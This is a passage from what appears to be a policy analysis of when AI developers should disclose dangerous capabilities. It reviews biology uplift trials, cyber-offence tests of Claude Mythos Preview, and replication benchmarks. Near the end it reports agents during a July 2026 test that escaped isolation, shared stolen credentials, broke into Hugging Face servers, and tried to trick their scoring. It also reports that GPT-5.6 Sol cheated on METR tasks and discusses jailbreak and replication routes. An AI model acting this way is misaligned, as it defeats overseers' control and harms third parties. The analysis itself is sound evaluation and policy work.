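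The trial's power, or its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, was much lower than planned. Hong and colleagues had aimed for 90% power, assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have been enough. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates for the two groups, 12% and 27%. Far fewer people finished, and at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

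The trial is more informative about very large effects. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the laboratory work by 4.7, as they did for written protocols in the British trial, about 25% of the model group should have finished. That is 3.8 times the rate in the internet group and well outside the interval. The two trials had different tasks and participants, so they don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that much of the advantage in written protocols did not carry over to novices' laboratory work.

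Some of the advantage from using a model may have carried over to the laboratory. People with a model were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, against 55% of the others. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also designed an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that people with a model were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Two fifths of the model group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

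The UK AI Security Institute gives a more worrying account of its own unpublished laboratory studies. Novices with a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to do so. However, motivation may explain this link, since keen participants may use every tool more. Hong and colleagues found no such link for cell growing, the only task where enough people succeeded to test for one. Two smaller laboratory trials, with eight and ten people, were inconclusive. In September 2026 the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still described the laboratory evidence as mixed, relying on the 2025 trial.

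### Precautions without proof

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI waited for a laboratory result. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the third of its AI Safety Levels, ASL-3, combined measures against the misuse of a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons with stronger security for the model's weights. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 before determining whether the model needed it. Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the key evaluations, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the stricter standard. It had already prepared the protections, and applying them early gave it a chance to refine them before it was sure they were necessary.

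OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user, was the first product the company classed as "High" for biological risk. OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on 17 July, three weeks into the laboratory trial. The company acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. It used the same reasoning for GPT-5, which launched in August while the trial was still running.

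The exam scores alone don't explain OpenAI's timing. The company had kept o3 below High, as the technology site BGR reported, although o3 had already outscored nearly all the virologists. ChatGPT agent then performed much like o3 on several biology tests and better on a few. On World-Class Biology, it got four questions out of ten right, while o3 averaged 1.5, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. That difference is weak evidence for a change of category. OpenAI also had to consider expert opinion and what the product could do that o3 alone could not. An outsider with the same scores could reasonably have applied the High rating one model earlier or later.

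Both companies told the public when they launched the product. Their decisions were cautious about safeguards, but they gave nobody outside time to prepare.

### A higher threshold that is harder to judge

By 2026 Anthropic treated its leading models by default as having reached CB-1, its policy's threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The company says it is hard to be confident whether a model has reached CB-1, but it applies the protections anyway. The difficult decisions now concern CB-2, the threshold for new weapons. In March 2025 Anthropic had already added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes.

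As of April 2026, a model reached Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" because they made such teams more productive. It instead required roughly the help that a team would get from constant access to a world-leading expert, and Mythos Preview fell short of that standard. Ten biologists had also tried to plan a catastrophe with the model, and graders found technical gaps in even the best plans.

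Anthropic said in April that it would probably change the wording of its CB-2 threshold, and by June it had. Under the new wording, a model reaches CB-2 only if it can replace the scarce human experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 is public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacks some of these and is available only to trusted partners.

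Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success, but that it could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise. This puts the model below the new threshold, though it might have exceeded the old one, read literally. Anthropic had announced its intention to change the threshold two months before it published these results, which is some evidence that it didn't make the change to suit them. Even so, a disclosure trigger is weak if the company it binds can redefine it between models.

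Anthropic called the June decision "much less clear" than earlier ones. The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams led by general biologists beat all three teams led by plant disease specialists. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

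The exercise had only six teams, and none worked without the model, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate. When Anthropic repeated it with five teams and the slightly more capable Mythos 5.1, the specialists did marginally better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The ranking of the teams therefore means little, though it is fairly plausible that the model closed most of the expertise gap on this task.

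Scores on the automated tests barely changed from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. The VCT score fell from 57% to 56%. On one of two longer virology tasks, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.77, below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, because Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped steps that earned marks. A trigger that required a gain on either test would not have prompted disclosure in June, when Anthropic was becoming less sure that its model was below the threshold.

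Small changes in the test software can affect scores more than changes in the models. After Anthropic later updated its version of the VCT, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55%, while Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%. The company doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right, but a disclosure rule triggered by each new record would have treated them as meaningful.

Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2 because the experts thought it rarely had new ideas and had poor strategic judgement, for instance carrying out plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory. It put the catastrophic risk from new weapons at "low, but higher than for any previous model", and restricted Fable 5's help with advanced biology even though the threshold did not require it to. These details were more useful to outsiders than the CB-2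 finding alone.

### When disclosure should have been due

A disclosure duty triggered by the knowledge test would have applied by early 2025, before anyone knew whether good answers helped people in practice. If the duty had instead required a significant laboratory result, it would not have applied, because the result Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session, was negative. Six days later, Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally, a model much more capable than any in the trial.

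This delay is hard to avoid. One of the trial's authors writes in a post for METR that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out during the trial itself. Money was a smaller problem. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench.

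The UK AI Security Institute reports estimates that open models, which anyone can download and modify, are four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones. By the time researchers report results from a trial on this schedule, open models may match the ones they tested, leaving no lead time before the capability spreads.

The post proposes laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests that developers run on every model still predict anything. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, so it doesn't suit models that people have already downloaded. A future trial the size of the 2025 one would almost certainly detect a fivefold uplift. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a result that large with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused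 outbreak.

The trial of written plans is the best candidate for a trigger that requires a developer to tell the public. It takes participants days rather than months, so it can fit before a release, and it measures what people achieve with the model, which the exam does not. It will produce some false alarms, because success on paper does not always carry over to the laboratory. These are acceptable when the only consequence is a published notice, and a later laboratory trial can correct them. Developers whose models reach expert-level exam scores could reasonably be required to run the planning trial and tell a regulator when to expect the result. For Mythos Preview, six weeks passed between the first internal use and the public account of its biological abilities.

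Such a rule must also specify what a new model is compared with. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift against the tools available in 2023, while the British and American trials used the internet without AI as the baseline. A comparison with the previous model would often miss gradual change. If three successive models each raise the odds of success by 70%, the odds rise almost fivefold in total, though no single step looks alarming. A fixed, old baseline shows the cumulative increase, but eventually every new model exceeds it, including those that add nothing to what attackers can already download. The old baseline is better for deciding when a developer must first report a danger, while a comparison with today's freely available tools is better for measuring how much a particular release adds to it.

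Safeguards affect the result as much as the baseline does. The models in the 2025 laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic runs its red-teaming and uplift trials on a "helpful-only" version of its models, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Even that version occasionally held back on dangerous biology questions, though the company thinks this happened too rarely to change its conclusions.

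Testing a model without safeguards measures what someone could get by stealing it or by using prompts to bypass its restrictions, which is known as jailbreaking. The UK AI Security Institute has found a jailbreak for every system it has tested, but finding one is becoming harder. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. Tests with safeguards measure what most users can get today, and the results can change whenever the company adjusts a filter. If only those results counted, a developer could truthfully report little uplift up to the day somebody stole the weights. Anthropic itself thinks that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of obtaining Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities. The result without safeguards should therefore trigger the duty to disclose, and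 the disclosure should include both results.

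## Cyber-offence: the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Evaluators can come much closer to the dangerous act in cybersecurity than in biology, where they have to stop well short of it. In a cybersecurity test, they can put real software on an isolated computer, let a model attack it and see whether the attack works. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview this way in early 2026 and, because of the results, decided not to offer the model to the general public.

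Someone attacking software usually finds a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the code, and then develops an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the owner did not allow, such as running the attacker's own program. The evidence that Mythos Preview was far ahead of earlier models is strong for developing exploits and weaker for finding vulnerabilities. Much of the later argument about the model came from confusing these two abilities.

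### Six weeks from first use to announcement

Early signs in training suggested the model would have very strong general abilities. Anthropic was worried enough to add a new 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. An early version passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. Over the following weeks, a small team had the model search for flaws in widely used software.

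The first warning came from the model's general ability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to attack software, and that the skill came with general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. A trigger tied to broad benchmarks would probably have fired for Mythos Preview, but it would not have identified cybersecurity as the danger.

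In March, Anthropic was still telling the public that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true, but staff were already using another model that turned out to be good at both.

The public learned of this on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, when Anthropic published the system card and a technical account of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, so it also announced a programme to help defenders fix as many flaws as possible first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and the terms limited all participants to cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million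 in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Many partners did not wait the full six weeks, having already used the model for several weeks by 7 April, and Anthropic described its discussions with US officials as ongoing. Anthropic had good reason to keep the details private, since developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. But a short notice in March could have warned hospitals, banks and volunteer maintainers outside the programme to prepare for many more urgent security updates than usual, without naming any flaw.

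### A policy without a cyber threshold

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy did not require the restricted release. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on the day internal use began, and the slightly revised *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) was in force by the announcement. Version 3.1 sets four capability thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage by a model, and automated research. None concerns people misusing a model for cyberattacks. A footnote in the system card confirms that the decision not to make Mythos Preview generally available "does not stem from" the policy.

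Anthropic's 30-day rule for publishing an analysis of riskier internal models was already in force. The rule covered only risks from the four thresholds, so the ability to break into every major operating system would not have triggered it. The sabotage threshold may have triggered it, because Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage to be higher than for earlier models.

Anthropic maintains a separate framework to comply with California's law on advanced AI, and that framework covers cyber-offence and sorts models into capability tiers. The gap was in its voluntary policy, which contained its promise to publish.

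The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member company names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that setting thresholds and testing models against them can be challenging. The Mythos Preview results illustrate this difficulty, because the tests that would have been easiest to write into a rule were the least informative.

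### What each test showed

Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles from hacking competitions in which the player breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 of them, with ten attempts at each, and the model succeeded every time. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark is no longer informative enough about leading models.

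The other tests left more room for improvement:

- CyberGym gives a model a description of a known flaw in an open-source project and asks it to trigger that flaw. It has 1,507 tasks.
- In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, named after a public collection of software, models attack roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic grades the worst crash on five tiers, from a simple crash to full control of the program.
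- The Firefox test starts from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the browser. The model has to turn one into a working exploit.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must take over step by step. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

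Two harder public benchmarks followed within weeks of the announcement. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and ExploitGym, which covers 898 flaws in widely used programs. Both require a model to produce a working exploit, not just a crash.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
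|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, success rate | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| The Last Ones, average steps completed out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| OSS-Fuzz, programs fully controlled | 0 | 10 |
| Firefox 147, working exploits | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, flaws exploited out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

CyberGym shows a solid improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but the exploit tests suggest a much larger change in capability. The CyberGym gap may be smaller than the table suggests, because Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI also found that about 5% of the tasks describe the flaw too vaguely, and suspects that the best models have essentially reached the benchmark's ceiling.

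The Firefox result calls for more caution because the test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines malicious code, and other defences. Nearly every successful attempt also relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 exploits show reliability more than variety. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

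Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, scored higher after the two most promising flaws were removed. It had apparently recognised these flaws and spent its effort on them, but could not exploit them. This result complicates any rule that relies on a threshold score from a single test.

In the ranges, which test a whole attack, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Real companies would be harder targets, because AISI's networks have no defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. Other outside testers working with Anthropic found similar limits. The model completed a simulated corporate attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, but failed in a simulated industrial network and found no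 new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

### New flaws in real software

To rule out contamination, Carlini and colleagues tested the model on zero-days, flaws that the software's developers do not yet know about. Mythos Preview found thousands that Anthropic considers serious, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected through five million passes by automated testing tools.

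Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely, and found a complete working exploit in the morning. This is the cyber equivalent of the novice uplift that biology trials measure, but the evidence is anecdotal. There was no comparison group, and Carlini and colleagues do not say how often such requests failed.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic offered two partial substitutes. Professional security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from its unpublished reports. It set itself a limit of 135 days after notifying the developer to release a report, and anybody can then recompute the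 hash to confirm that the report existed in April and has not changed since. A disclosure rule could use hashes in the same way, since they let a company make a claim that others can verify later without revealing the flaw now.

The decision to restrict the release was based on this field evidence rather than a benchmark score. Cheng and colleagues write that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks was one of the main reasons for the careful release, and that no public exploit benchmark at the time was hard enough to measure it. Tests built around a particular threat can therefore saturate just as broad ones do, and may do so when a regulator most needs them.

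A trigger could name a real-world result, such as a model taking full control of a fully patched, widely used program without human help. OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level works roughly this way. Such a trigger has no maximum score, and searching for flaws can be cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, about a hundredth of the price of the 2025 biology laboratory trial, though expert review of the findings costs extra. The trigger's main weakness is that a developer who never looks for flaws will never report any, so the rule would also have to require a search and set a minimum budget for it.

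### Why the model seemed no better than GPT-5.5

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests that spring, and no catastrophe followed its launch. Some observers concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. In June, Epoch AI gathered the public evidence and combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, a cyber-only version of its capabilities index.

On that index, progress since early 2025 forms a roughly straight line. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of it, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, so a model on the trend line would reach the same level around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap slightly, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain, but Epoch AI considers it much better at developing exploits.

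The models had looked equal for two reasons. The first was that testers had used different versions of Mythos Preview. Some had an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training was complete, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger version in April. AISI tested both, and the earlier checkpoint completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as GPT-5.5. The newer one completed it in six, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

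The other reason was saturation. AISI has six self-contained hacking tasks that it estimates would take experts at least eight hours each. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Even older models were close on some easier tasks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Mythos Preview's results on AISI's isolated challenges were broadly comparable with those of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

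The Cyber-ECI could not have triggered disclosure in April. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which researchers released after the announcement. An index calculated on 7 April would have relied more on Cybench and CyberGym and probably shown a smaller jump. The index is better suited to checking a company's claim two months later than to deciding when the company must disclose a capability.

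A rule also has to specify which versions of a model it covers. AISI points out that a later checkpoint of the same model can change estimates of what leading AI can do. If a duty to test applied only once per named model, testing the early checkpoint could have satisfied it, and the stronger later checkpoint would have needed no new report.

### The case that Anthropic exaggerated

The sceptics' best evidence concerns finding flaws. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is among the most heavily audited software in the world. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

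AISLE, a security startup, went further and claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If that is right, attackers already had part of the capability that Anthropic was holding back. Anthropic's own work supports the general point. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6, which was available to anyone, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious.

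Maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on curl, so the flaws those tools could find were gone before Mythos Preview started. Curl is therefore a good test of whether the model finds what other tools miss, but a poor guide to how it would perform on software that nobody has scanned. As for the small models, recognising a flaw in a suspicious piece of code is easier than finding one among millions of lines, and a model that flags real flaws may also flag harmless code. Neither case is evidence about exploits, where the measured gap was largest.

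Spending is a more serious problem for Anthropic's account. Epoch AI found that the number of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the model's release, but also with up to $100 million of free use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

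The Firefox results show how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* compares that total with the 22 found by Opus 4.6. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that even one such bug would have been a red alert in 2025. The twelvefold increase reflects a leap in ability only if the two searches cost about the same.

The OSS-Fuzz test gives a fairer comparison, because each model had one run at each entry point. Mythos Preview produced at least twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6 and took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none. This fits Epoch AI's conclusion that there was a clear jump in developing exploits, but that it is uncertain whether there was one in finding flaws on a fixed budget. Epoch AI thinks the model is better at finding flaws mainly because it raises fewer false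 alarms and better judges which flaws matter. That still saves defenders a lot of work, since people have to check every report.

Anthropic also stood to gain from a dramatic announcement, which brought the company attention and put its most expensive model in front of some of the world's largest software buyers. Once the free credits ran out, these buyers would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. Epoch AI warns against treating the partners who praised the model as neutral, because they had received it free.

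However, keeping the model off general sale presumably cost Anthropic revenue, and the strongest results do not depend only on the company's own claims. AISI is a government body and ran its own tests. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench, but gave the full transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. The supportive opinions from the first day are weaker evidence, because almost all the information available then came from Anthropic. For example, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), by an independent developer, backed the restriction on 7 April.

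If Anthropic exaggerated, it exaggerated the model's ability to find flaws. A trigger based on the number of flaws found would have measured spending as much as ability, and would have been easy to dispute. The evidence available in April would have shown more clearly whether a trigger based on working exploits had been met.

### After the announcement

By early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. A week later, the company released a slightly stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, nine weeks after saying that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. Anthropic relied on safeguards for this release. When a filter detects a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

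The improvement over Mythos Preview was modest this time. On CyScenarioBench, which requires models to carry out complete simulated operations, Mythos 5, the restricted version without that filter, succeeded in 36.7% of attempts, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. A trigger that compared each model only with its predecessor might not have prompted a disclosure in June, even though the public release changed who could reach the capability. The danger now depended on the filters, which Anthropic describes as extremely difficult but not impossible to break. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the company later sorted cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. In October it opened its less restricted models to qualifying security professionals through three tiers of access.

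Also in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would require developers to test for offensive cyber capability and publish the results. Its own safety policy had not required this in April.

Government testers have had to keep rebuilding their tests. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. AISI can still calculate these figures only because it limits how much text a model may process. Without the limit, the models succeed too often for the calculation to work. AISI is now building ranges with active defenders, which would also answer the question its April tests left open.

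The newer public benchmarks have also saturated quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench about four months after the benchmark had set Mythos Preview apart from every other model. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available within six to twelve months. OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out "Critical" capability in Astra, so defenders outside Glasswing had about four months between the first public warning and the next one.

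## Autonomous replication: RepliBench and the Hugging Face break-in

In the cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a person chose the target and told the model to attack it. Autonomous replication would not need a person to direct it. A model with this capability could obtain money or computing power, copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control, and keep running there without human help. The developer cannot switch off copies it cannot find, so a useful disclosure trigger has to take effect while models can still do only some of these steps.

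### The components of replication

The UK AI Security Institute designed a benchmark called RepliBench to measure those parts. In the 2025 RepliBench paper, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into four stages: obtaining resources, getting the model's own weights, copying them onto new hardware, and persisting there for a long time. They then wrote 20 families of smaller tasks, such as renting a server from a cloud company or passing the identity checks these companies run on new customers.

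Black and colleagues tested five models, which developers have long since replaced. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine when only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted. The scoring was generous, because one success in ten attempts was enough to pass. Models could rent servers and copy out weights that had little protection, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. They concluded that no model yet posed a credible threat of replicating, though this was changing quickly.

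By the end of 2025, the institute reported success rates of about 60% on its replication tests, up from 5% in 2023. It still thought a real attempt would probably fail, because a model would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing.

A model's chance of completing a chain of stages depends heavily on how many attempts it gets at each one. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts at a stage. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to work, the chance p of success in a single attempt satisfies 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, which gives p ≈ 6.7%. With ten attempts at each of four such stages, the model would complete the whole chain about one time in 16. With one attempt at each, it would do so about one time in 50,000. Real conditions are often closer to the single-attempt case, because a cloud company may block a customer who fails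 an identity check, and a clumsy attempt to copy the weights may alert the security team.

The same arithmetic can also understate the danger. If 20,000 agents each had that one chance in 50,000, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 33%. Agents that share what they learn could do better, since one can start where another got stuck. A model may also find a way around a stage it cannot pass, such as by using someone else's account instead of opening its own. Evaluators could avoid these assumptions by testing the whole chain, but a successful test in the real world would itself be the autonomous replication they want to prevent.

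METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides more recent evidence on the components. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed whether these could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, which need not involve copying weights. It judged that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. They could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company actively looking for it.

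### METR's time horizon

Replication would also require a model to work through a long task without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a general measure of this ability, the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent is expected to complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it. The time horizon does not measure how long an agent can run by itself, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

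METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, of which there are more than a hundred, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which has the form

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time), σ is the logistic function that also underlies the Epoch index, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists recent horizons at both 50% and 80% success. These two points determine the curve, so we can extend it to a task that would take an expert 24 hours.

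| Model | 50% horizon (95% range) | 80% horizon | Implied success on a 24-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes | 40% |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by 43%. A developer that had promised to report every doubling would have had to report Opus 4.6 only if the promise referred to the 50% horizon. Even then, the two models' ranges overlap so much that the developer could have disputed the doubling.

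The time horizon falls between a broad benchmark and a threat-model evaluation. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and specify no attacker, obstacle or harm, but evaluators use the result in arguments about particular threats. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR examined three threat models for GPT-5 in 2025, including rogue replication, and put the model's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. If setting up a lasting copy of a model would take a skilled person weeks, a model that fails half of the tasks that take such a person two hours is very unlikely to succeed.

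This argument for ruling out autonomous replication gets weaker as the time horizon grows. But a long horizon doesn't show that a model can replicate autonomously, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and agents do worse on messier work. An escaped copy of a model would also face people trying to shut it down, which few software tasks involve.

The test became too easy for the newest models within about six months. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, but relatively few of them were too hard for the newest models. With so few tasks left to separate the models, choices in the analysis began to affect the results more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had barely affected the results for older models, and the correction cut the time horizons of recent ones by up to 20%. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Mythos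 Preview and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The June measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was even worse. METR (2026) detected more cheating by it than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Any threshold between those two figures would have been useless, because whether the model crossed it would have depended only on the scoring rule. By early October, METR had logged no update to its public page since May.

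Even a repaired test would be slow and would leave out internal models. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a measurement and publishes the result only once the model is public. The events of July 2026 mostly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them for hacking ability. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), in which two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research reconstruct the central days of the break-in from OpenAI's records.

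On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, one of the exploit benchmarks on which Mythos Preview had done well. An estimated 30% to 40% of the benchmark's targets are impossible to exploit in the way the task demands. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the scoring program.

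On 10 July one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face and posted them. The agents expected to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scoring worked. The next day hundreds of them stopped what they were doing and joined the attack, and about 700 eventually took part. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this phase joined quickly, although agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

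The Hugging Face break-in was not autonomous replication. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's July statement describes a model copying its own weights to another computer. The agents ran on OpenAI's machines throughout, and their activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, partly because many of their runs had ended.

The agents did, however, manage some of the components. OpenAI (2026) found that they had used four accounts on four other services, one of them to store data. Wijk and colleagues describe tools that kept sending information to the board after the agents that set them up had stopped running. Identity checks had been among the hardest RepliBench tasks for the 2025 models. The 2026 agents avoided these checks by using other people's accounts, so a low score on that component would have been falsely reassuring.

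### The order in which outsiders learned of it

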